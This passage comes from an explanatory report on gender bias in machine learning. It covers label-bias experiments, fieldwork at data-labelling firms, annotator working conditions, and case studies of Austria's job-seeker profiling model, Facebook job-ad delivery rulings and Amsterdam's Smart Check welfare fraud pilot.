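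The main comparison does not fully support this conclusion, because a model that uses the speaker's voice will make choices that differ from the word counts, whatever it has learned from them. A fairer test of word-by-word copying would remove the audio and then compare the model's choices for each word with the counts.

A second group of models, with a different design but the same training data, chose the right form for only 39–50% of feminine terms. This is clearer evidence that data alone does not determine bias. These models used the speaker's voice less effectively and relied more on preferences learned in training. Rebalancing the data might therefore help less than improving how a model uses the audio, although a system that infers gender from a voice will misgender some speakers.

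### Missing people, wrong labels and proxies

Many systems that affect people's jobs or loans predict an outcome from a table of records, with one row per person. Retraining these models takes little computing, so researchers can change the data and observe the effect instead of relying on a correlation. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this with five datasets of records and two of medical images.

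One set of experiments removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. Another introduced label bias by changing some of that group's positive outcomes to negative ones. In a hiring dataset, this would mean recording some successful female engineers as failures. Both sets of experiments tested the models on unaltered data.

Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies:

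gap = true positive rate for the advantaged group − true positive rate for the disadvantaged group.

Two of the collections allowed a comparison of men and women. One contains American census records from 1994, from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other contains chest X-rays, in which a model looks for disease. The gaps were:

| Change to the training data | Income records | Chest X-rays |
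|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Removing 80% of the women | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Removing all the women | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Reversing 20% of women's positive labels | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Reversing 80% of them | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Reversing all of them | 0.55 | 0.48 |

In the income records, reversing one in five of women's positive labels did as much damage as removing every woman. Across the seven collections, label bias generally predicted unfairness much better than under-representation did. A likely reason is that similar facts, such as education and hours worked, predict a high income for both sexes, so a model can learn most of the pattern from men. But a model trained on wrong labels learns a false pattern for women.

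The models did not receive gender as an input, so they could learn to treat women differently only through proxies. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of these proxies by training another model to predict gender from the remaining information. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 for the income records and almost 1 for the X-rays. In two other collections, where the score for predicting the disadvantaged group was below 0.7, even reversing every positive label did not significantly widen the gap. Removing the strongest proxies from the income records also reduced the effect of wrong labels.

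These results suggest that adding more women's records may not make an employer's hiring tool fairer if managers have underrated women in the past. With 20% of women's positive labels reversed, the gap in the income predictions was about the same whether or not the training data included women. But Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to use these findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend reserving scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing.

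They also propose a data bias profile, a short summary with a number for each of the three problems:

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. For the income records, which are 68% male, it is 0.36.
- Separation difference compares how well a model's scores distinguish positive from negative cases in each group. Wrong labels usually make this harder for the group they affect.
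- Proxy strength is the score for predicting gender from the other information.

A developer can calculate all three without a second, unaltered dataset. But the profile has no threshold for how much bias is too much, and Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate records of unequal groups. In the unaltered income records, for example, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. A model can predict these incomes accurately and still reproduce the inequality behind them.

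### Changing the text and retraining a language model

Similar experiments on language models could provide stronger evidence than a fitted line. Researchers would need to train at least two models that differ only in the gendered text they learn from, then give them the same prompts. Repeating each training run with different random starting values would show how much the results vary by chance. Using several versions of the corpus, with different shares of women in each job, would show whether a larger change in the data produces a larger change in the model. Applying the same post-training to all the models would show how much of the effect remains.

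The main obstacle is the cost of pretraining a large model even once. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduce this cost by repeating only part of the training. They start from a saved copy of a partly trained model and choose test sentences on which it later shows the bias. They find documents in the next batch of training data that mention the relevant professions, and swap the gender of the pronouns. They then train the saved copy on the altered batch and compare the result with the original model at the same point in training.

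Both models have the same starting parameters and see the same other documents, so a difference in bias is good evidence that the swapped pronouns caused it. Nadkarni and colleagues applied the method to gender bias and factual knowledge, and concluded that existing ways of finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases or abilities. The method leaves earlier training unchanged, so a small effect could mean the model had already learned the stereotype from previous batches.

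An approach that takes fewer resources is to train a finished model further on balanced text. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), researchers selected news sentences that mention occupations and added a copy of each with the gender reversed. For example, they paired "The guy programmed at his computer" with a sentence about a woman at her computer. This experiment can test a remedy, but it provides less evidence about the original cause, because new text could counteract a bias whether the bias came from the old text or from the way the model learned.

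Smaller models could make it affordable to repeat pretraining from scratch. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes testing changes to pretraining data on BabyLMs, language models trained on a small corpus. Men appear more often than women both in that corpus and in the one used for BERT, an older and larger language model, and the resulting models also lean towards men. This similarity makes BabyLMs plausible models for trying out changes, but researchers would still need to repeat the most important experiments on larger models, which may learn rarer or less direct associations from their much larger corpora.

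## Studying the people and organisations that make datasets

Ceccon and colleagues could see how wrong labels affect a model because they had altered the labels themselves. In an ordinary dataset, somebody else chose the categories, wrote the instructions and hired people to label the data. Researchers can seldom tell from the finished data how this was done, so some study the people who make a dataset as well as its contents.

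Some researchers who study how datasets are made call their approach "studying up", a term from the anthropologist Laura Nader. Anthropologists had mostly studied people with little power, and she wanted them to investigate elites too. For a dataset, studying up means examining the companies that order and pay for the data, as well as the workers who label it.

### The objection to the word "bias"

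Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to a common definition of data bias as a systematic distortion, measured by comparing the data with reference samples. They argue that no undistorted version exists, because data records choices that people made within budgets and business plans, often on a client's instructions.

One example from Miceli and colleagues is Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 its software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as false, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. An engineer might blame unbalanced training data and add more Indigenous names, which Miceli and colleagues consider correct but insufficient because it leaves open who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the rule at all.

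Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers and found that darker-skinned women were up to 44 times as likely to get the wrong label as lighter-skinned men. Miceli and colleagues question the obvious remedy, which is to train the classifiers on more photographs of darker-skinned women. They ask where those photographs would come from and who would label them. They also doubt that people whom police have long surveilled would benefit from software that recognises their faces more reliably.

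The argument about choices is stronger than the argument about truth. Measuring a skew requires a stated reference, which need not be true. For example, comparing a corpus with an even split doesn't imply that half of all engineers are women. Some labels are also wrong, and the figure of 44 would mean nothing if they weren't. But somebody has to choose the categories and the reference, and the calculation doesn't show who chose them or why.

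Helen Nissenbaum, who helped to classify computer bias in 1996, and Julia Powles have called the focus on bias "a seductive diversion". In Miceli and colleagues' account of this criticism, researchers hear both that they can remove bias from a system and that bias pervades society, so they keep working on a task they can never finish and don't ask whether anyone should build the system. The engineering firm might spend years adjusting its CV scores without discussing whether software should rank applicants at all.

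Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, traces similar blind spots to the way Americans talk about discrimination. She argues that work on fair algorithms has copied three limits of that tradition: looking for individual bad actors, considering one kind of disadvantage at a time, and concentrating on a narrow set of goods. All three limits matter for the hiring tool. The manager who introduced the deduction for career gaps meant no harm. A tool that scores women and men equally on average could still score disabled women lower. A fair share of interviews would not make up for a demeaning summary of a candidate's career.

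Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism* (2020) turns this kind of criticism into questions about who does the work on a data project, who benefits from it and whose priorities it serves. D'Ignazio and Klein also want researchers to examine gender together with race and other sources of disadvantage. They warn that people stop noticing a classification once it is in place and come to see it as "the way things are".

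### Fieldwork at two labelling firms

Answering "who" questions usually requires talking to people. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied two firms that label pictures for other companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

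The researchers spent several weeks at the firms in 2019. They watched annotators at work, sometimes joined in, and collected clients' instructions. They also conducted 24 interviews, some of them with managers at larger labelling companies and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

They analysed this material using grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop their categories from what they observe instead of testing a hypothesis. They marked passages with 28 short codes, such as "briefing" and "struggle over meaning". They then grouped the codes into seven broader categories, returning to the material to check and revise them. Finally, they linked the categories to one central theme, the imposition of meaning.

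Annotators had little say in what the labels meant. At both firms, they usually took a doubtful case to a superior instead of settling it with colleagues. In Buenos Aires, a question could pass from a reviewer to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client. People at the firms told the researchers, in effect, that "quality" meant doing what the client expected.

Miceli and colleagues interpret this using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that others accept as natural. Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that they reflect the interests of whoever had the power to choose them.

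One project at a data-labelling firm in Buenos Aires shows that a client can influence labels without giving any instructions. The firm had to count the vehicles entering a petrol station in a video and choose its own categories. The team began with five, including cars, vans and motorcycles, then argued about whether an SUV was a car. Members worried about what the client wanted, and the quality analyst said they tried to see the task as the client would. But the job was a trial for a large contract, with rival firms labelling the same footage, so the team had an unusually strong reason to guess the client's wishes.

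Other research focuses more on the annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people's backgrounds affect how they label data. For example, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms. Over 60% of those in the US are women, while in most of the world the majority are men. A company that wants messages labelled for harassment could therefore get different labels depending on the country where it recruits.

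These findings are compatible with the fieldwork, because tasks differ in how much they leave to the annotator's judgement. Annotators told to mark each face as male or female have little room for opinion, while those deciding whether a message is harassment have a lot, unless the client defines harassment in detail.

### A gender label from email to dataset

Miceli and colleagues observed a third project, in Sofia, that shows most of the history of a gender label. A local company wanted labelled photographs for a face-recognition model for mobile phones. The pictures looked like an ordinary phone gallery, with selfies, couples and a child holding a cat.

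| Stage | What happened | What the finished dataset would show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The client emailed a list of labels. Under "sex" it gave two options, male and female. | Two values in one column |
| Briefing | A project manager passed the instructions on. The firm's founder did not know where the photographs came from or whether the people in them had agreed to this use. | Nothing |
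| Labelling | Three annotators, one of them the project manager, worked from appearance. They said the categories were straightforward. | A label for each face, with no record of any doubt |
| Doubtful cases | The firm's practice was to ask the client and accept the answer. The project manager recalled no questions from the team. | Nothing |
| Checking | The project manager reviewed the boxes around the faces, and the founder was responsible for overall quality. | Nothing |

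Suppose an auditor receives the result and counts 5,400 male faces, 4,600 female faces and no blanks. The count shows a modest skew towards men, but it does not explain why the column has only two values. The annotators may have had no other option, as here. They may have had a third option and never used it, or somebody may have deleted the unclear faces afterwards. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the auditor can find out which is correct only by reading the instructions or asking the people involved.

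If all three annotators had labelled every face and never disagreed, this would show that they applied the instruction consistently, but the people in the photographs might still have chosen different labels.

The email also built gender into its age categories. These included "boy or girl", "man or woman" and "old man or old woman", so an annotator could not give the age of anyone over two without also giving a gender. Deleting the sex column would have left this information in the age column.

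An intern assessing the firm's social impact suspected that clients preferred a contractor "that doesn't ask too many questions". She also thought it was hard to explain the subtleties of race and gender to workers who spoke a different language from their managers. The founder considered the project controversial but doubted that clients would spend time or money on such issues.

The researchers did not interview the client company that wrote the email, so they can say where the two-gender rule entered the process but not who at the company thought of it. An engineer may have copied the list from an older dataset, or a phone manufacturer may have asked for it. Perhaps nobody considered any alternative. Finding out would require studying the company itself.

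### Instructions, dataset papers and histories

Documents can answer some of these questions when interviews are impossible. Labelling instructions are the most direct evidence of what a client wanted. A researcher can compare the options they offer with plausible ones they omit, and check how they treat unclear cases and who may change the rules. This shows the limits annotators worked within, but not how closely they kept to them. The main difficulty is obtaining the instructions. In another Sofia project, on photographs of damaged cars, the client did not let Miceli and colleagues publish its detailed labels because it considered them a strategic advantage.

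Published papers about datasets are easier to obtain. Researchers select a set of papers and record how, or whether, each one covers the same list of topics. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues did this for facial analysis datasets. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), Scheuerman's team found that dataset creators often did not specify how annotators had assigned gender and race, and generally presented the categories as indisputable.

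Similar reading can show what a field values. Creators of computer-vision datasets tend to put efficiency before care, and to present themselves as impartial instead of saying how their position affects their choices. They also give more attention to the model than to making the data. But a paper contains only what its writers chose to report. Some may have taken great care over gender labels and cut the description to meet a page limit.

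In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose writing a history, or "genealogy", of benchmark datasets, the standard collections that researchers use to compare models. The aim is to find out how and why people created a dataset, whose values influenced the choice of data, and which circumstances could have turned out differently. They later wrote such a history of ImageNet, using the main texts about its creation and influence. The assumptions they found include that more data is always better and that the work of labelling it need not be visible.

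Technical studies of how ImageNet was labelled support the case for studying its history. Paullada and colleagues describe research showing that crowdworkers mostly confirmed whether a given object was visible in a picture, although each picture could have only one label, which might therefore refer to something in the background. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset using the original procedure, the new version had different statistical properties. Much of the difference came from how they combined several workers' answers into one label, and changing the required level of agreement produced very different datasets.

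The level of agreement required between annotators could matter for gender too. If a creator keeps only the faces on which every annotator agrees, people whose appearance doesn't fit a familiar pattern of masculinity or femininity are the most likely to be excluded. The remaining labels would look unusually reliable, and a count of the finished data would not show that anyone was missing.

### Pay and working conditions

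Researchers who study data work also ask whether annotators are in a position to question an instruction. In surveys that Díaz and colleagues review, the median wage on two large platforms was roughly $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum. For every paid hour, workers spent another 18 minutes on unpaid tasks such as looking for work. In one survey, 94% had done work that a client rejected or did not pay for, and some platforms let clients keep rejected work.

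In interviews with data workers in Latin America, Miceli and colleagues met a retired Venezuelan woman who labelled data to supplement a monthly pension worth about one US dollar. Another Venezuelan did the work to avoid leaving his family for harvest work in Colombia. Workers in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour, yet all those interviewed were proud of the work. Many came from families of cleaners and builders and were the first in their family to have a desk job.

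A worker who depends on this income and risks losing access to the platform has good reason not to argue about a gender category. But the surveys and interviews describe pay and conditions, not how labels change when conditions improve. To measure that, a researcher could pay some annotators for every answer, including answers that question the instructions, and compare their labels with those of annotators on the usual terms.

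Low pay is still common. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite research from 2024 and 2026 when they describe data work as often badly and irregularly paid, isolating, and physically and mentally distressing. They also repeat an earlier fieldwork finding that the labels annotators assign are more likely to reflect clients' views than their own.

### Who decides what a good model is

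Branford and Kraft extend the argument from training data to benchmarks. A benchmark combines a dataset with a scoring rule, so its creators decide which answers count as correct. A high score brings a developer prestige, citations and customers. Because data is expensive to collect and label, developers have little reason to pay for material on people or places that the benchmark leaves out.

In an earlier study, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler counted what was in 20 benchmarks that test how well models answer questions, and investigated who had made them. Several had too many questions about men and about Western places. Reports on the benchmarks were often vague about who the annotators were, and Western elite institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks.

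Branford and Kraft conclude that benchmarking marginalises some groups even though most of the people involved mean well. They hold well-funded companies more responsible than others because those companies have the power to change the system. The paper is a philosophical argument and presents no new measurements. Its account of incentives is plausible, but the 20 benchmarks don't show that a shortage of questions about women makes models worse at answering them. Testing that would require comparing models that developers had tuned to different benchmarks.

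### Small samples, closed doors and claims that are hard to refute

The fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia is good evidence that a client can determine a label, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Miceli and colleagues chose firms with clear hierarchies to make labelling decisions easier to trace, and expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers, so they studied places where they were most likely to find this kind of influence. Managers at the larger companies described similar layers of control, which suggests the finding applies beyond these two cities, but this rests on the accounts of four people.

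To gain access to the firms, the researchers had to sign non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from revealing confidential details about clients. In Sofia, the founder helped select the interviewees, many of whom spoke too little English to explain themselves fully. Annotators who disagreed with the categories might therefore have found it hard to say so, or might not have been interviewed at all.

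Outsiders can avoid some of these restrictions by testing a product. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) tested Google's search-by-image tool with 48,200 pictures of people and compared the labels the tool returned for men and women of different races. It combined this audit with a study that listed the companies, positions and gender of individuals in the technology industry. This approach can show what a product does and who holds senior posts, but it can't show that those people made the decisions behind a particular label.

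A more basic problem is that some claims about power fit almost any observation. The project manager in Sofia found the gender labels easy, and Miceli and colleagues treat such reactions as a sign that annotators have come to see the client's categories as natural. If he had objected, that would also have been evidence of imposition. His answer may only mean that most of the faces were easy to label. Similarly, if a company leaves a group out, critics can call this exclusion, and if it includes the group, they can say the company wants better scores or a larger market, as Branford and Kraft fear.

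Researchers could test a narrower version of the claim by recruiting annotators from one pool, dividing them at random and giving everyone the same photographs. One group would choose between male and female, another could also answer "unclear", and a third would describe each person in their own words. If the labels varied much more between the groups than within them, the instructions would matter more than the annotators' individual views. Nearly identical labels across the groups would greatly weaken the claim about imposition for this task.

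Another criticism is that the approach gives developers too little practical guidance. Lockwood (2026) writes in *Equity Bias* that data feminism and similar approaches have had limited influence because they lack concrete methods that work within existing institutions. This is one independent researcher's assessment, made while introducing her own framework. Several practical guides do exist.

Miceli and colleagues suggest four questions for a dataset's documentation: whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning the categories reflect, who resolved disagreements, and who decided whether a label was correct. For the photographs in Sofia, the answers would take a few lines. The labels served a face-recognition product, the client supplied the categories and decided doubtful cases, and the labelling firm checked the results. A reader would learn more about the gender column from these answers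 than from the totals for men and women.

Díaz and colleagues offer a longer set of questions, from formulating the task and selecting annotators to releasing and maintaining the dataset. Ciston wrote *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* for people who use data that others have made. The guide's advice includes checking where the data came from at every stage, talking to the people it affects, and stopping a project if necessary. Like datasheets, these guides help a team decide what to ask and record, but clients can still refuse to answer. Miceli and colleagues report that clients often treat such information as a trade secret and documentation as a costly extra.

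### Whether measuring bias diverts effort

Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued in 2020 that measurement can support structural change by diagnosing problems, although they do not regard diagnosis as a solution. A measurement can show how an old injustice appears in a new system, in a form that is hard for a company or a government to dismiss. They also argue that computing can force institutions to state their goals precisely and can show where a technical remedy cannot work.

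The critics themselves rely on such diagnoses. Miceli and colleagues use the figure of 44 to introduce their argument about face recognition, and without it they would have found it harder to show that darker-skinned women had a particular reason to complain. Examining what datasets contain has also forced changes. Tiny Images was withdrawn, and Paullada and colleagues report that a large part of ImageNet was removed after Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen exposed offensive labels on pictures of people.

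But removing a dataset does not change how people make the next one. The year after Tiny Images was withdrawn, the creators of LAION-400M again gathered more pictures from the web than anyone could check by hand, and the dataset included pornographic pictures of women. The audits had correctly identified the problem, but the practice that caused it continued. This supports Powles and Nissenbaum's view that fixing individual systems is not enough.

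Their stronger charge, that work on bias takes effort away from more important questions, needs a different kind of evidence. It would have to show that researchers or companies would otherwise have spent the time and money on labour conditions, or on deciding whether to build a system at all. A company that stopped measuring bias might just as easily address neither. Miceli and colleagues are more moderate, saying that research on "debiased" systems is not bad and calling for more cooperation between those who study bias and those who study power.

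The two could cooperate on the photographs in Sofia, for example. An investigator could ask a sample of the people pictured how they describe their own gender and compare their answers with the labels. This would show how many people the two categories misdescribe. The investigator could also use the client's email to find out who has the authority to change those categories.

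## Investigating the institutions that use AI systems

An organisation that uses an AI system decides what the system should predict, which employees see the result and what happens to the people it picks out. These decisions leave no trace in the training data, and the companies that produce the data often know nothing about them. Investigators can study them by asking five questions about the organisation. For the engineering firm that ranks job applicants, the answers might be:

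| Question | Main evidence | Answer for the engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| What did the organisation want? | Policy documents, interviews with managers | To spend less time reading CVs |
| What outcome did it choose to predict? | Technical documents, code | Whether its recruiters would have hired the applicant in the past, which is not the same as whether she would do the job well |
| Who acts on the result? | Interviews, records of how often employees overrule the tool | Recruiters, who read only the 40 highest-scoring CVs |
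| Who can appeal? | Letters to applicants, complaint files | Nobody in practice, because applicants don't know that a tool ranked them |
| Who pays for errors? | Outcome data, split by gender | The applicant in 63rd place, while the firm never learns what it missed |

Policy documents show what managers planned, or what they wanted outsiders to believe. Interviews can reveal how employees really use a tool, if they feel free to talk. A records request under a freedom of information law can produce the code itself, but these laws mostly cover public bodies. In a field test, an investigator uses a live system as any customer could and records what it does. This needs no permission, but it can't show why the system behaved as it did. Outcome data, which records what happened to each person, is the best evidence of harm, but usually only the organisation has it.

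### Austria's forecast of who will find work

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model to predict job seekers' chances of finding work and planned to use it nationwide from the start of 2021. Advisers would see whether a person's prospects were high, medium or low, and people in the medium group would get the most support.

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) analysed the model while the AMS was preparing to use it. The AMS wanted more efficient counselling and more effective programmes. Allhutter and colleagues linked the design to austerity politics, in which an underfunded agency has to decide whose training is worth paying for. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* later studied the same model and describes a score based on each person's employment history and personal characteristics. The AMS built separate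 versions for people with incomplete records, such as immigrants and young adults.

The model was a regression, a formula that adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. Such a formula could give a woman a lower total than a man with an otherwise identical record, and lower the total further for women with care duties but not for men with them.

Such weights could be accurate. If employers are slower to hire mothers, a correct forecast of a mother's chances of being hired will be lower. But the formula then treats the employers' behaviour as a characteristic of the applicant.

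A lower score could help or harm a woman, depending on which group it put her in. Suppose the medium group runs from 30% to 70%. A man with a 72% chance of finding work is in the high group, while a woman with the same record and a 67% chance is in the medium group, so she gets more help than he does. But a man at 32% still qualifies for an expensive course, while a similar woman at 27% falls into the low group and probably does not. The harm comes from the rule that ties support to the groups, so checking whether the forecasts were correct would not reveal it.

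That rule had a weak basis. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the medium group would therefore not bring the expected gains. The AMS had predicted how likely people were to find work, but to spend its budget well it needed to know how much a course would change that:

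benefit of a course = chance of work with the course − chance of work without it.

Someone whose chance rises from 20% to 35% benefits more than someone whose chance rises from 50% to 55%.

The legal dispute concerned whether the system or an adviser made the decision. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system because it considered that the system lacked a sufficient legal basis and amounted to prohibited profiling. The AMS replied that its advisers made the final decision. A federal court sided with the AMS in December 2020, but the authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, which sent it back for a fresh review. On 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court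 allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound describes the ruling as support for its continued use. The ban also covered stored data, so the AMS deleted everything in autumn 2020 and lost work worth about €2.5 million, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that it would not revive the project.

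The courts did not settle whether the tool would have been fair to women. In its first decision, the federal court relied partly on guidelines meant to stop advisers from accepting the score without question. Guidelines only show what advisers should do, so an investigator would also want to know how often advisers overruled the score, and whether they did so equally often for women and men. The tool was banned before it had been used long enough to find out.

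### An advertisement that cost more to show to women

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) used a field test to investigate a system from outside. They studied an online advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser explicitly intended it to reach both sexes equally, but fewer women than men saw it.

The advertisement was shown to more men because younger women cost more to reach. Online platforms typically sell each chance to show an advertisement by auction, and advertisers of all kinds compete for younger women's attention, which raises the price. A program designed to get the most views for a given budget therefore shows the advertisement to men more often.

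Suppose an advertiser has €600, and showing its advertisement costs 1.5 cents per man and 2 cents per woman. If the program buys only men's views, it gets 40,000. If it buys equal numbers of men's and women's views, it gets about 17,100 of each, or 34,300 in total. Reaching women equally would therefore reduce the audience by about 14%, and a program will avoid that loss unless instructed to accept it.

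Rewriting the advertisement or rebalancing a training set would not correct this imbalance. The program could produce it without associating engineering with men, and the companies that outbid the advertiser may have been selling unrelated products such as shampoo. The platform could correct the imbalance, for instance by giving job advertisements a fixed share of views for each gender, but no single bidder could. The imbalance therefore results partly from the auction rules, which the platform chose, and partly from a market that no institution controls.

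Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other major platforms, so one company's software is unlikely to be the cause. But advertising prices change, so their test, published in 2019, is better evidence of how such an imbalance can arise than of its size today.

### Facebook job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

A field test can also start a legal case. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from a job site, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women.

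Higher prices for women's attention cannot explain both results. If price were the only cause, advertisements for preschool teachers would also have gone mostly to men. Facebook's algorithm learns from what users click on. If men click more often on vacancies for mechanics, it will show those vacancies to more men, and a woman who would have applied may never see one.

Women's rights groups in both countries joined Global Witness in filing complaints. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination is roughly what American courts call disparate impact. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the ruling is based on Dutch equal treatment legislation, which is based on European law.

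The rules of evidence mattered as much as the test. Global Witness had not seen Facebook's code, but its results created a presumption of discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to Meta. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not show that this was harmless. If the burden had not shifted, Meta could have won by keeping its algorithm secret.

The complainants also found that some age groups saw the advertisements more often than others, but the institute found no age discrimination, their lawyer Berty Bannor told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

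France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling the following month, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that the company was assessing its options. In the Dutch case, Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 account of both cases mentions no appeal. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

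In an earlier statement, Meta said it did not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. This rule stops an employer from excluding women, but it doesn't stop Facebook's own algorithm from showing an advertisement mostly to men. It also means an employer who notices the kind of imbalance Lambrecht and Tucker found can't pay for a second campaign aimed at women.

The test shows that the skew arose after the employer had written a neutral advertisement and before any recruiter saw an application. An audit of the employer's hiring would have missed it, because women who never saw the vacancy would not appear in the employer's records. The test counted views, so it cannot show how many women would have applied or how many lost out on a job.

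### Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam gave outsiders far more access than Meta did. The city had built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, requested the code and documents, and the city sent them immediately. The group describes its analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

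The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. In one document, it predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. An investigation can be harmful even if officials find nothing, because they can demand bank statements, visit people's homes and delay payments.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender or nationality, but the designers knew that other facts could act as proxies for them. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

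#### Four ways to measure a wrong flag

Before testing for bias, the city had to decide what a fair result would look like. The choice matters because different measures can favour different groups. These were the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
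| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share need no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted mistaken investigations to burden each group equally.

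#### What changed in the live trial

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

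The data scientists then reweighted the training data so that some records counted more than others. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared in the test data.

They did not try to correct the difference between men and women. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned the city that reweighting by nationality could, for example, leave the model unfair to women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports later found that full-time parents who needed no investigation had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

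When the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

The figure of 22% is uncertain because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would fall to about 3%.

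Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. But a higher threshold might not have changed which groups the model wrongly flagged. It is also unclear whether the pilot can be compared with the caseworkers' screening. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers.

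#### Why the city stopped

The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to keep testing for about another year. But he said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and the politician in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such bias. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

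Amsterdam's institutional bias remained after it ended the pilot. The city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women more often than men. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times.

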